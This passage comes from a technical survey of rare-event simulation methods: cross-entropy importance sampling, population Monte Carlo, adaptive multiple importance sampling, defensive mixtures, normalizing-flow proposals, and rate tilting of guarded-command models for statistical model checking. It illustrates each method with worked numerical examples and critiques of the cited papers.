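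Some of the tiny errors, such as the 0.01% for the oscillator, are luck. An average of 50 estimates that each vary by 16% should be off by about 2%. For heat flow, the older method with one component did nearly as well as Safe-ICE. Safe-ICE's advantage is clearest in problems with several failure regions. Adding components to the older method made it less accurate in every problem in the table.

The three-region result with fewer components is the most worrying. Single estimates varied by only 7%, but their average was 24% off because the light-tailed draws missed the third region. Repeating the simulation and checking that the answers agreed would not have revealed the error. Safe-ICE reaches that region more often, but its average was still 8% off. Gao and Karniadakis acknowledge that the heavy tail stops helping in high dimension, where nearly all draws from a standard normal lie at about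 the same distance from the origin.

### What the convergence theorems cover

Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein prove that the multilevel algorithm reaches the failure threshold in finitely many rounds with probability one. They assume that failure has positive probability under every member of the family, and that the algorithm can lower the elite fraction or enlarge the sample whenever the level stops rising. Under further regularity conditions, as the sample grows, the fitted parameters converge to those with the smallest divergence.

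The method must be able to lower the elite fraction, as one of their examples shows. Suppose that ten independent repairs each take an exponential time with a mean of one hour, and that failure means every one of them takes at least 1.6 hours. The probability is e⁻¹⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. If the proposal has mean v, the best 10% of runs reach the level v ln(10)/10 ≈ 0.23v, and the refit sets the new mean to that level plus one hour. Even with unlimited samples, the mean settles at 1.30 hours and the level at 0.30, so the level never reaches 1.6. An elite fraction of 0.2% lets the level reach 1.6 hours, but then 1,000 runs give only two elite samples for fitting ten means.

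The cross-entropy method can converge to the best member of a family and still give a poor proposal. In the same example, the best independent exponential distributions have a mean of 2.6 hours and a relative variance of about 55,000, so a relative error of 10% would take 5.5 million draws. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 160 times as many, but the normal example needed only 570. In *A study on the cross-entropy method for rare-event probability estimation*, Homem-de-Mello (2007) presents a version that does not fix a family in advance and proves some convergence properties for it too.

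For Markov chains, the family can be rich enough to contain the ideal proposal. Ridder (2018), in *Asymptotic optimality of the cross-entropy method for Markov chain problems*, lets every transition probability vary freely, for a chain that fails if it reaches a bad state before returning to its start. The best probability of moving from state a to state b is then

E[I · N(a, b)] / E[I · N(a)]

where N(a, b) counts the moves from a to b in a run and N(a) counts all moves out of a. In other words, it is the share of departures from a that go to b in failing runs. Ridder proves that these probabilities give exactly the zero-variance distribution.

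In practice, the proposal q has to be learned from samples. Ridder claims that the resulting estimator is logarithmically efficient if the divergence of q from q⋆ stays between two positive constants as failure becomes rarer. One step of the proof assumes that if the average of ln(q⋆/q) is bounded, then the logarithm of the average of q⋆/q is bounded too. This does not follow in general, as the earlier example with failures above 5 or below −10 shows.

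In Ridder's own test, on a single queue with arrival rate 0.8 and service rate 1, ten rounds of fitting and 1,000 final runs gave a relative error that seemed to stay bounded up to a queue length of 250, where the probability is about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁵. The Markov chain for this queue has one free probability for each queue length. But a program can have millions of states, most of which no training run ever visits, so its transitions have to share parameters, for instance one for each command in the program text.

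## Adaptive multiple importance sampling and population Monte Carlo

The cross-entropy method normally discards each round's runs after fitting the next proposal. Population Monte Carlo moves a population of proposals at once, and adaptive multiple importance sampling keeps every run and reweights it as the proposals improve. Statisticians developed both for Bayesian problems, where the target density is known only up to a constant. Rare-event problems have the same form, because the zero-variance distribution q⋆(x) = I(x) f(x)/p is known except for p. If I(x) f(x) is used as the unnormalised target, the average weight estimates p.

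### Moving a population of proposals

Cappé, Guillin and colleagues, in *Population Monte Carlo*, described the basic method in 2004:

1. Start with N points.
2. Move each point xᵢ to a new position xᵢ′, drawn from a density k(xᵢ, ·) around the old one.
3. Give the new point the weight I(xᵢ′) f(xᵢ′)/k(xᵢ, xᵢ′). The average of the N weights estimates p.
4. Pick N of the new points with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and return to step 2.

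If the moves can reach every failure, every round gives an unbiased estimate, so the user can stop at any time, which is not true of a Markov chain.

Later versions choose each move from several fixed densities, such as short and long steps, and learn how often to use each. Douc, Guillin and colleagues (2007), in *Convergence of adaptive mixtures of importance sampling schemes*, prove that the learned proportions converge to those that minimize the Kullback-Leibler divergence, provided that the weights use the density of the whole mixture. Simpler versions do not benefit from repeated updating.

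Cappé, Douc and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Importance Sampling in General Mixture Classes*, also learn the component densities. Their proposal is a mixture of D densities q_d with shares α_d. After each round they compute ρ_d(x), the probability that component d produced the draw x, and update

α_d ← Σ ω̄ᵢ ρ_d(xᵢ) and μ_d ← Σ ω̄ᵢ ρ_d(xᵢ) xᵢ / Σ ω̄ᵢ ρ_d(xᵢ)

where the ω̄ᵢ are the weights scaled to sum to one and μ_d is the mean of a normal component. This is expectation-maximisation with weighted draws, and it minimises the same forward divergence D(q⋆‖q) as the cross-entropy method. The divergence is convex in the shares but generally not in the other parameters, so the fit can stop at a poor local optimum.

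They monitor the fit with exp(−Σ ω̄ᵢ ln ω̄ᵢ)/N, which estimates exp(−D). This would be about 0.2 for a standard normal conditioned on exceeding 5 and a proposal with mean 5. A perfect proposal gives 1, but so does a proposal that fits one failure region perfectly and never samples another.

### Dividing by the mixture of all proposals

In the basic method, a point's weight depends only on the density used to move it, so a failure region can lose all its points. Suppose two regions hold 60% and 40% of the failure probability, and the steps are too short to cross between them. A point's average weight is then the probability of its region, so each round multiplies the ratio of points in the larger region to points in the smaller by 1.5. If the regions start with equal numbers of points, the smaller one has fewer than 2% of them after ten rounds, and soon it has none.

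The remedy is to divide by the average density of all the proposals in use. If proposal q_t produced N_t draws, the deterministic-mixture weight is

w(x) = f(x) / [(N₁q₁(x) + … + N_T q_T(x))/(N₁ + … + N_T)]

for every draw, whichever proposal produced it. Veach and Guibas introduced this weighting in 1995, and it gives an unbiased estimate if the proposals are fixed in advance. In the two-region example, a small group now has a small density in the denominator, so its points weigh more, and resampling returns the groups to 60% and 40% on average. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes the resulting version of population Monte Carlo as much more robust.

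Mixture weights also protect against a proposal that is too narrow. Suppose a failure occurs when a standard normal variable exceeds 5, and half of the draws come from a normal with mean 5.2 and standard deviation 0.2, and half from one with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the weight of a failure as a multiple of p.

| Position of the failure | Narrow proposal alone | Wide proposal alone | Mixture |
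|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 13 | 6.4 |
| 5.2 | 0.94 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 32 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 6 × 10¹² | 0.0006 | 0.0012 |

The narrow proposal fits typical failures well, but its density falls much faster than the nominal density, so its weights are unbounded and its estimate has infinite variance. If we pool the two samples and keep each draw's original weight, the pooled estimate also has infinite variance. If we instead use the mixture density as the denominator of every weight, that denominator is at least half the wide proposal's density, so no weight exceeds twice the wide proposal's weight at the same point. A relative error of 10% takes about 170 draws from the mixture, compared with 570 from the wide proposal alone.

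### Reweighting every past sample

Cornuet, Marin and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling*, apply these weights to proposals learned one after another:

1. Draw a first sample from a broad proposal, compute the weights and fit a new proposal to the weighted draws.
2. Draw a sample from the new proposal. Weight each draw against the mixture of all proposals used so far.
3. Add the new proposal to the denominators of all earlier draws and recompute their weights.
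4. Fit the next proposal to all the draws, old and new, and return to step 2.

"Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling" uses as its standard proposal a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails, and matches its mean and covariance to those of the weighted draws. If the first proposal was poor, its draws lose influence as better proposals enter the denominator of the importance weights.

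They compared the method with the same adaptive scheme using ordinary weights, on a banana-shaped target with up to 20 dimensions. With 200,000 draws in 20 dimensions, mixture weights cut the mean squared error to about a quarter for the mean of the first coordinate and to about 70% for its variance. Each figure comes from only ten repetitions, and their results varied widely. In a problem from population genetics, the method took about 20 minutes to produce results similar to those of a two-hour Markov chain run.

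Cornuet and colleagues warn that the method can hardly recover from a poor first sample, because it adapts only to regions it has already sampled. In the banana test, they used half of the draws for the first sample.

### Why recycling breaks the usual proof

With ordinary weights, a draw's weight depends only on that draw and earlier ones. Each round is therefore unbiased given the past, and errors from different rounds do not build up systematically. Most convergence proofs rely on this martingale property. Recycling breaks it because an early draw's weight also depends on later proposals, which depend on that draw.

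A two-draw example shows the bias. The model has one possible failure, with nominal probability p. The first proposal produces it with probability 0.5. The second produces it with probability 0.9 if the first draw was a failure, and 0.5 otherwise. Each failure drawn adds p divided by the sum of the two proposals' failure probabilities to the estimate. The expected estimate is 1.9p/1.4 ≈ 1.36p after a failure on the first draw and 0.5p after a non-failure. The average is 0.93p, which is about 7% too low. Ordinary weights give exactly p on average.

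Cornuet and colleagues acknowledge the bias and prove convergence only when the size of the last sample grows and the sizes of the earlier samples stay fixed, which is not how they recommend using the method. They note that fitting the proposals to separate simulations would remove the bias, but this gives up much of the saving.

Marin, Pudlo and Sedki (2012), in *Consistency of the Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling*, found a fix that needs less computation. They fit each proposal only to the latest sample, with ordinary weights, and recycle all the samples once at the end. If the sum of 1/N_t over all rounds is finite, where N_t is the sample size in round t, the fitted parameters converge to their ideal values and the recycled estimate converges to the true value. Sample sizes that grow as t² satisfy this condition, but constant or linearly growing sizes do not. In 100 repetitions of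 a two-parameter genetics problem, the modified algorithm was more accurate than the original for the same number of draws.

The theorem guarantees convergence, but a finite run can still be biased. The theorem also requires the estimator to have finite variance under every proposal in the family. Normal proposals with a fitted variance fail this condition in the standard normal example, because the fitted variance can drop below one half.

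### Defensive mixtures

Mixture weights cannot help in a region that none of the proposals covers. A defensive mixture, which Hesterberg proposed in 1995, therefore adds a broad density φ to the learned proposal q̂:

q(x) = (1 − δ) q̂(x) + δ φ(x), which gives w(x) ≤ f(x)/(δ φ(x))

If φ is the nominal density, no weight exceeds 1/δ. The relative second moment is then at most 1/(δp), so the method needs at most about 1/δ times as many draws as plain Monte Carlo, however bad q̂ is. This guarantee is weak for a rare event. Suppose failure means landing above 5 or below −5, and q̂ is the normal with mean 5. Giving 10% of the draws to the nominal distribution lowers the relative variance from 10²³ to 8.7 million. A 10% relative error would still require 870 million draws, and an estimate from a thousand draws would almost certainly be about half the true probability.

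The result is much better if φ reaches failures often. If φ is instead a normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, about five draws in every thousand land below −5, and about 21,000 draws are enough.

In *Safe adaptive importance sampling*, Delyon and Portier (2019) reduce the defensive share over time. Their q̂ is a kernel density estimate, a sum of small bumps centred on earlier draws and scaled by their weights. They keep the ordinary weights, so the martingale argument still applies. If the defensive share falls to zero slowly enough, the estimate's asymptotic variance is the same as if every draw had come from the target. The density is learned more slowly in higher dimensions, but this limit does not change.

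In a test whose starting distribution was far from the target, their method had about a hundredth of the squared error of two Markov chain methods. But for rare events, both natural choices of target have drawbacks. If the target is the nominal distribution, the limiting variance is the same as plain Monte Carlo's. If it is q⋆, the theorem does not apply directly, because it assumes a smooth density and q⋆ drops abruptly to zero at the failure boundary.

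*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) drops the fixed component and constrains the covariance of every learned one, so that all of them can move towards the failures and still have sufficiently heavy tails. In the standard normal example, this means keeping each variance above one half. The method uses no draws on a broad component, but it also reserves none for finding missed regions.

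### Error bounds for estimated proposals

Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann (2026), in *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions*, ask how an error in the learned proposal affects the final estimate. They assume N learning samples that approximately follow the target, a density fitted to them, and n fresh draws from that density. Let A be the expected area between the fitted density and the target density, which is at most 2. If the target is q⋆, their bound becomes

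E|p̂/p − 1| ≤ n^(−1/2) [1 + (4nA)^(1/3)]^(3/2)

As n grows, the right-hand side approaches 2√A, so this bound can guarantee an average error of 10% only if A is below 0.0025. The actual error may be much smaller.

For a kernel density estimate in d dimensions, the two sources of error balance when the number of estimation draws, n, is proportional to N^(2/(d+4)), where N is the number of learning samples. Ignoring constants, 100,000 learning samples in one dimension would be matched with only 100 estimation draws. Aeckerle-Willems and colleagues call this split inefficient and recommend a defensive mixture. With the mixture, the error falls as n^(−1/2) for any N, and better learning only reduces the constant. They shrink the defensive share as N^(−1/(d+4)). In their one-dimensional test, it was about 17% at 200 learning samples.

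When the target is q⋆, a perfect proposal would leave zero variance, so the defensive bound is proportional to n^(−1/2) N^(−1/(2d+8)). For a fixed total of N + n runs, the bound is smallest at n = (d + 4)N, which assigns one sixth of the runs to learning for one input and one fifteenth for ten inputs. This is a rough guide, since the learning rate again assumes a smooth density. A sharp failure boundary slows learning, which makes it better to assign an even larger share of the runs to estimation.

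The calculation also leaves out the computation needed to find the first failures. The bounds for learning samples from a Markov chain assume that the chain soon becomes nearly independent of its starting point, which is false for a chain stuck in one failure region. Even independent samples can miss a region. The paper constructs a target with two equally probable peaks, where all N samples come from the left-hand peak with probability 2^(−N). When this happens, the estimate is badly wrong without a defensive component, and for any n the peaks can be made so narrow that n draws do not correct it.

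### Choosing between these methods and cross-entropy

Recycling earlier draws takes more density evaluations. Over 50 rounds of 1,000 runs, the cross-entropy method evaluates a single-component proposal 50,000 times, while adaptive multiple importance sampling evaluates every proposal at every draw, or 2.5 million times. If a run takes a second and a density evaluation takes a microsecond, the runs take 14 hours and the density evaluations 2.5 seconds, so recycling adds almost nothing to the total time. For a fast model, the density evaluations can take most of the time. Delyon and Portier's kernel estimate takes on the order of n² operations for n draws. They reduce this to roughly n^1.5 by using about √n randomly chosen earlier draws, with little loss of accuracy.

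The proposal can also change how long each run takes. Badowski therefore compares proposals by multiplying the variance by the average time per run. In one experiment, the proposal that did better on this measure had a higher variance but a shorter average run time.

Keeping old samples helps preserve failure regions. If the cross-entropy method finds a region in one round and misses it in the next, it refits without that region. In adaptive multiple importance sampling, a failure far from all the proposals keeps a large weight, so it draws later fits towards its region. The modification by Marin and colleagues loses this benefit because it leaves old samples out of the learning steps to make the proof possible. A single Student distribution may still settle between two regions, so problems with several regions need a mixture.

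The cross-entropy method works better when no early run fails, because it lowers its threshold until some runs qualify. When the other two methods target q⋆ directly, they give every run a weight of zero and have nothing to resample or fit. In the normal example, the first failure would take about 3.5 million nominal draws on average.

Versions for rare events therefore borrow the idea of intermediate targets. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, replace the failure indicator with a smooth function, approach the true target in stages, and use a defensive mixture to explore at the start. Their final estimate uses deterministic-mixture weights. Like the cross-entropy method, their method needs a score for how close each run came to failing.

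## Normalizing flows and variational objectives as learned proposals

A mixture of normal or Student distributions may need many components to follow a long, curved failure region. A normalizing flow is more flexible because it passes draws from a simple distribution through an invertible map, built from neural networks, that can shift, stretch and bend the distribution.

### An exact density from an invertible map

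Let z be a draw from a base density r, usually a standard normal, and let x = T(z), where T is invertible and differentiable. The change-of-variables formula gives the density of x:

q(x) = r(z) / |det J(z)|

J(z) is the matrix of partial derivatives of T at z. T multiplies a small volume around z by the absolute value of this matrix's determinant, so if T doubles the volume, it halves the density of the draws.

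When failure means that a standard normal variable exceeds 5, the ideal map is T(z) = −Φ⁻¹(p Φ(−z)), where p is the failure probability. It turns a standard normal draw into a draw from the zero-variance distribution q⋆, and sends z = 0 to 5.13, the median failure. The formula contains the unknown p, so in practice the map has to be learned from simulations.

With many inputs, a general determinant takes too long to compute. The popular RealNVP design avoids this by splitting the inputs into two halves, A and B, and changing only one of them in each layer:

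x_A = z_A and x_B = z_B · exp(s(z_A)) + t(z_A)

Here s and t are neural networks. The log determinant is the sum of the outputs of s. Successive layers swap the halves, and their log determinants add.

Importance sampling needs both draws from the proposal and their densities, and *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) notes that many flows make both easy to obtain. The density is in the denominator of the weight, so a noisy estimate of it biases the result even if the estimate itself is unbiased.

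In *Variational autoencoder with weighted samples for high-dimensional non-parametric adaptive importance sampling* (2023), Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and colleagues use a variational autoencoder as the proposal. The autoencoder draws a short hidden vector, and a neural network turns that vector into the mean and variances of a normal distribution for x. The density of x is then an integral with no closed form, so they draw 1,000 hidden vectors once and keep them fixed. This makes the proposal a mixture of 1,000 normals, whose density can be computed exactly.

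Demange-Chryst and colleagues tested their method on a ten-dimensional target with two equal peaks, using ten rounds of 10,000 draws. It found both peaks in 72 of 100 runs and missed half the target in the other 28. A mixture of two normals found both in only 7 runs, although it had the right number of components. The researchers cannot explain the difference.

### Forward, reverse and chi-squared objectives

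One way to train a flow is to minimise the forward divergence D(q⋆‖q). This leads to the cross-entropy objective, which fits the flow to weighted failures by maximum likelihood. This requires a sample that already contains failures, but not the gradient of the score.

The reverse divergence takes its average over the flow's own draws:

D(q‖q⋆) = E_q[ln q(X) − ln f(X) − ln I(X)] + ln p

A single non-failure makes this infinite, so a smooth positive function h replaces the failure indicator I. Substituting x = T(z) and dropping constants leaves

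E_r[−ln|det J(Z)| − ln f(T(Z)) − ln h(T(Z))]

to minimise. The first term stops the flow from collapsing to a point, the second favours outcomes that are likely under the nominal density f, and the third favours failures. The usual training method differentiates all three terms, so it needs a differentiable score. A different gradient estimator weights the gradient of ln q instead and does not differentiate the score. *Training normalizing flows with computationally intensive target probability distributions* (2023) shows that its variance vanishes once the flow matches the target, which need not be true of the usual estimator.

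The two divergences can give very different proposals. Suppose failure means that a standard normal variable lands above 5 or below −5, and we fit a single normal with free mean and variance. The forward fit has mean 0 and standard deviation 5.2. A third of its draws are failures, split between the two sides, and about 2,700 draws give a relative error of 10%. For the reverse fit, suppose h falls by a factor of e for every 0.1 by which a draw misses the nearer threshold. The best normal then covers only one side, with mean 5 or −5 and standard deviation 0.24. Its reverse objective, E_q[ln q − ln f − ln h], is 14.4, compared with 29.2 for the wide normal. In any realistic run, importance sampling from the one-sided normal would give about half the true probability.

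A flow that can represent both regions has no such conflict, because either divergence is smallest when the proposal equals the target. Training can still lose a region, because the reverse objective gets no signal from places the flow has stopped sampling, and the forward objective penalises a missing region only if the training sample contains failures from it.

A third option is to minimise the relative second moment M, which is one plus the chi-squared divergence and directly determines the estimator's variance. Its gradient is

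∇M = −E_q[I(X) w(X)² ∇ln q(X)] / p²

The forward divergence has the same gradient, except that w/p replaces w²/p². Squaring the weights makes the gradient noisier. For a standard normal above 5 and a proposal with mean 8, it takes 46,000 draws to estimate the average weight to within 10%, and 133,000 to estimate the average squared weight. The noise is therefore worst early in training, when the proposal is still poor.

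Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows*, found that their flow trained much worse with the forward divergence than with the reverse. They estimated the forward divergence with reweighted draws from the flow itself. If the flow moves to a region where the target density is almost zero, all the weights become tiny, so the estimated loss is close to zero even though the true divergence is huge.

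*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* avoids this by drawing the training sample from a separate, fixed proposal that already reaches the failures. For the event that a standard normal variable falls above 4 or below −4, fitting a normal mixture with the forward divergence gave a coefficient of variation of 0.54% with 100,000 draws, compared with 0.75% for the reverse divergence. So Gao and colleagues' result probably reflects where they drew the training sample more than a weakness of the forward divergence.

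### Training through easier events

A flow that starts at the nominal distribution produces almost no failures, so Gao and colleagues train it in stages. Failure means g(x) ≤ 0, and they choose decreasing thresholds a₁, a₂, … that end at 0. At each stage the target is the nominal density multiplied by

h(x) = exp(min(τ(a − g(x)), 0))

which equals 1 where g(x) ≤ a and decays outside. The constant τ is usually between 10 and 30. A hard indicator would fail here even if every draw satisfied g(x) ≤ a, because the loss would then contain no trace of the boundary and would pull the flow back towards the nominal distribution.

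Each stage adds eight layers and freezes the earlier ones. The new layers start close to the identity map, so a stage's first draws come from roughly the distribution the previous stage learned. Gao and colleagues recommend making each event about ten times rarer than the last, so a probability of one in a million takes about six stages.

One of their tests has two standard normal inputs, and failure means landing in one of two discs of radius 1 centred at (3.8, 3.8) and (−3.8, −3.8). The failure probability is 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. Four stages took 32,000 runs, and the estimate took a few dozen more. Its base-10 logarithm was off by 0.11 on average, a factor of about 1.3. If we knew where the discs were, an equal mixture of two normals, centred on each disc's closest point to the origin, would give a 10% error with about 1,100 draws. Most of the flow's runs therefore go to finding the failures.

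Across ten problems with 2 to 62 inputs, the typical error ranged from a factor of 1.2 to 4. The method had the lowest error on nine of them, though it often only narrowly beat subset simulation, a splitting method that uses Markov chains. The analyst has to choose the thresholds by hand, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation.

### Sampling in the latent space of a trained flow

Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, train a flow on ordinary simulations instead of failures. The flow maps a standard normal variable z to the distribution of the simulator's outcomes. They then run the cross-entropy method in the latent space of z, where the nominal distribution is simple and spherically symmetric. They can reuse the same flow if the definition of failure changes.

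The method maps some representative failures into the latent space, encloses them in the smallest possible ellipsoid and scores each draw by its distance to that ellipsoid. It was tested on a wheeled robot, a drifting racing car and an F-16 pulling out of a dive. In the table, coverage is the share of real failures that have a proposal draw nearby. The last row is the relative error that plain Monte Carlo would have from counting failures in the flow's training runs.

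| | Robot | Racing car | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Failure probability | 0.0072 | 0.0062 | 0.0043 |
| Runs used to train the flow | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Coverage, latent space | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Coverage, original space | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Average error of the estimate, latent space | +48% | −4% | −61% |
| Average error of the estimate, original space | −54% | −1% | −100% |
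| Plain Monte Carlo on the training runs | 3.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

The last row weakens the case for using the method to estimate a single probability, because counting failures in the training runs would have been more accurate in all three problems. The latent-space search does find failures better. It also gives more consistent estimates for the racing car, where estimates in the original space have a small average error but a spread of 66% between repetitions. But the F-16 estimates, which varied by only 0.1 percentage points, were all about 61% too low.

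An ellipsoid that encloses too much could explain the robot's overestimate, but not the F-16's underestimate. Error may also come from the weights, which are computed using the flow's distribution as the nominal one, so any inaccuracy in how the flow models the simulator carries over into the estimate.

### Repulsive flow mixtures

Helal and Elvira train several proposals together. Each proposal passes its own normal distribution through a flow that they all share. The flow captures the overall shape of the failure region, and the separate normal distributions can cover different parts of it.

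Their loss combines the forward and reverse divergences, with the forward share falling from about 50% to 10% during training. They also reward each component for differing from the mixture, which pushes the components apart. An invertible map leaves these differences unchanged, so the reward affects only the starting normals. Training needs no gradient of the score, because each update reweights a batch of draws whose scores the simulator has already computed.

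Every problem uses 72,000 runs in total, with 700 rounds of 100 runs followed by 2,000 runs for the estimate. In a test with 100 to 300 inputs and probabilities near 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, the coefficient of variation rose from 6% to 13% as the number of inputs grew, compared with 23% to 25% for subset simulation. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 160 million runs to reach 13%. But the test is easier than its dimension suggests, because failure depends only on nine of the inputs and the sum of all the inputs.

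A second test used a funnel-shaped nominal distribution, in which one input sets the spread of all the others. With 51 inputs, an earlier method with a single flow used 305,000 runs and gave estimates that varied by only 3% but averaged less than a quarter of the true probability. Helal and Elvira's estimates varied by 7%, and their average was within 1% of the true probability.

Even with repulsion, the number of components matters. When failure means that the product of two standard normal inputs is above 10 or below −10, there are four separate failure regions. With batches of 100, the relative error was 49% for two components and 2% for four. Increasing the batch size to 1,000 only reduced the two-component error to 38%. Helal and Elvira use the same repulsion strength throughout and report no results without repulsion, so its effect is unclear.

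### Separated regions, thin tails and training cost

A continuous map cannot split a connected distribution into separate pieces, so a flow with a single normal base always leaves some draws between separate failure regions. These draws contribute zero to the estimate and do not bias it. But if the failure regions lie below −5 and above 5, a one-dimensional map needs a slope of about 400 near z = 0 to keep only 1% of draws between them, and such a steep map is hard to train.

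A base with several components removes the need for such a steep map. Gibson, Hoerger and Kroese (2023) used one in *A Flow-Based Generative Model for Rare-Event Simulation* to simulate a randomly moving particle that has to pass through one of two slits and reach a screen. With 100, 500 and 1,000 inputs, between 90% and 92% of the flow's paths succeeded. However, they had aimed one base component at each slit in advance, and a high success rate does not show that the weights are well behaved.

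Thin tails are harder to rule out. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* finds that fitting a normal proposal by reverse divergence, as with cross-entropy, can make it too narrow for the estimator to have finite variance. On four of seven test problems, the paper's initial fitting method gave a zero or non-finite estimate in all 20 runs when the variances were unconstrained.

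The constraint prevents this for normal mixtures, but not necessarily after a flow reshapes the mixture. On the two-disc problem, adding a flow still reduced the coefficient of variation from 0.72% to 0.40%. Helal and Elvira use a defensive mixture during training but leave it out of the final estimate, so it does not bound their final weights.

Training can also take more runs than it saves. Gibson and colleagues trained a flow to estimate the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 3, which is 0.00135. The trained flow needed only 376 draws for a 1% relative error, but training it took 30 million draws, while plain Monte Carlo would have needed 7.4 million for the same error.

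Staged training has greatly reduced the number of runs needed, and the saving grows as failures become rarer. Plain Monte Carlo with 72,000 runs reaches a 10% error when the failure probability is about 0.0014, so a flow that needs as many runs for the same accuracy is worthwhile only for rarer failures. Gao and colleagues put the limit for their method at about 10⁻⁴. These figures exclude the runs used to choose thresholds, temperatures and numbers of components, and Helal and Elvira tuned every method separately for each problem.

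## Using the commands of a Markov model as tilting parameters

Many models of engineered and biological systems are written as a handful of commands, such as "a pump breaks" or "a crew repairs a pump", each with its own rate. A sampler can make failures common by raising some of these rates and lowering others. This leaves far fewer parameters to adjust than in a normalizing flow, which has to learn thousands of network weights before it produces failures reliably.

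### Checking a model by simulation

Model checking uses software to verify a precisely stated property against a precisely stated model. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM compute the property's probability by exploring every state the system can reach. Rarity does not hinder them, as *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) points out, but the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of components. Statistical model checking avoids listing the states by simulating many runs and estimating the probability from the share that satisfy the property. The property is typically a statement about the order of events, such as "all the pumps break before the system returns to full working order".

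Rare failures are as hard to estimate with this method as with any other use of plain Monte Carlo, so researchers have adopted importance sampling, the cross-entropy method and splitting. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) notes that these methods typically give a point estimate or an approximate confidence interval.

### From commands to the probability of a run

A guarded command has a guard, which is a condition on the current state; a rate, which may depend on the state; and an action, which changes the state. For a chemical reaction that joins a molecule of A and a molecule of B into one of C, the guard requires at least one A and one B. The rate is proportional to the number of A molecules times the number of B molecules, and the action removes one of each and adds a C. The same command covers every state in which the reaction can happen.

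In each state, every command whose guard holds has an exponentially distributed waiting time, and the command with the shortest time executes. Let r_k(s) be the rate of command k in state s, or zero if its guard fails, and let R(s) be the sum of all the rates in that state. Command k then executes with probability r_k(s)/R(s), and the probability of a run is the product of these fractions over its steps.

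Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards (2012), in *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking*, give each command a positive multiplier λ_k, which is the same in every state. Under the proposal, command k wins with probability

λ_k r_k(s) / R_λ(s), where R_λ(s) = Σ_j λ_j r_j(s)

Dividing the nominal probability of a run by its probability under the proposal gives the weight

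w = ∏_k λ_k^(−U_k) × ∏_t R_λ(s_t)/R(s_t)

where U_k is the number of times command k executes and s_t is the state before step t. The simulator can update this product as the run proceeds, without ever listing the states. Since all the multipliers are positive, every failure that the model allows remains possible.

### Fitting one multiplier per command

The multipliers come from the cross-entropy method, which fits the proposal to weighted failing runs by maximum likelihood. For this family, the method has to maximise

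Σ I w [Σ_k U_k ln λ_k − Σ_t ln R_λ(s_t)]

where I is the failure indicator, the outer sum is over the simulated runs, and each weight w comes from the multipliers that produced the run. Doubling all the multipliers leaves every probability unchanged. Apart from this freedom of scale, Jégourel and colleagues prove that the maximum is almost surely unique, so a search cannot get stuck on a lower peak. The reason is easiest to see in terms of the logarithms of the multipliers. The first term in the brackets is linear in them and ln R_λ is convex, which makes the whole expression concave.

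There is no closed formula for the maximum, because R_λ contains all the multipliers at once. Jégourel and colleagues therefore put the current multipliers into R_λ and update each one by

λ_k ← Σ I w U_k / Σ I w Σ_t [r_k(s_t)/R_λ(s_t)]

The update multiplies the old λ_k by the number of times command k executed in the failing runs, divided by the number expected under the current proposal in the same states. A command that failing runs use more than expected gets a larger multiplier. When the two counts agree for every command, the update leaves the multipliers unchanged, and they are the best ones.

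Jégourel and colleagues do not prove that the process reaches that point. Applying the update repeatedly to one fixed set of weighted runs never lowers the objective, because the logarithm lies below its tangent. But their algorithm draws new runs in every round, and when few of them fail, noise can push the multipliers in the wrong direction.

The update would give a multiplier of zero to any command that appears in no failing run. Jégourel and colleagues halve the multiplier instead, so the command may still appear in a later round. They also rescale the multipliers after each round to keep their sum constant.

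The first round must contain at least a few failing runs. If the event's rarity does not depend on any particular command, random multipliers may be enough to produce some. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2016), in *Rare Events for Statistical Model Checking*, suggest starting instead by choosing uniformly among the commands whose guards hold.

### A fault counter

The smallest useful example has two commands. A system starts with one fault. While any faults remain, one command adds a fault at rate 1 and the other repairs a fault at rate 10, so at each step the count rises with probability 1/11 and falls with probability 10/11. The system fails if it reaches three faults before zero.

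A failing run must go from 1 to 2 and from there to 3, but it may first go back and forth between 1 and 2. With m falls it has m + 2 rises, and its nominal probability is (1/11)^(m+2) (10/11)^m. Adding these up gives

p = (1/121) / (1 − 10/121) = 1/111

Only the ratio of the two multipliers matters, so the family has one free parameter, the upward probability b. An average failing run has 10/111 falls and 232/111 rises. The cross-entropy optimum is the share of rises among all steps:

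b = 232/242 ≈ 0.959

This corresponds to multiplying the fault rate by 232 and leaving the repair rate unchanged. With enough runs, a single update reaches it from any starting point, because both commands have the same rates in both states. The table shows the results for other values.

| Upward probability b | Share of runs that fail | Relative variance of one run |
|---|---|---|
| 1/11 (nominal) | 0.9% | 110 |
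| 0.5 (uniform choice) | 33% | 2.5 |
| 0.940 | 94% | 0.084 |
| 0.959 | 96% | 0.106 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 1.8 |
| 0.995 | 99.5% | infinite |
| 1 | 100% | 0, but the estimate is 8% too low |

About 11 runs at the cross-entropy optimum give a relative error of 10%, compared with 11,000 for plain Monte Carlo. The value that minimises the variance is slightly lower, at 0.940, but the difference hardly matters.

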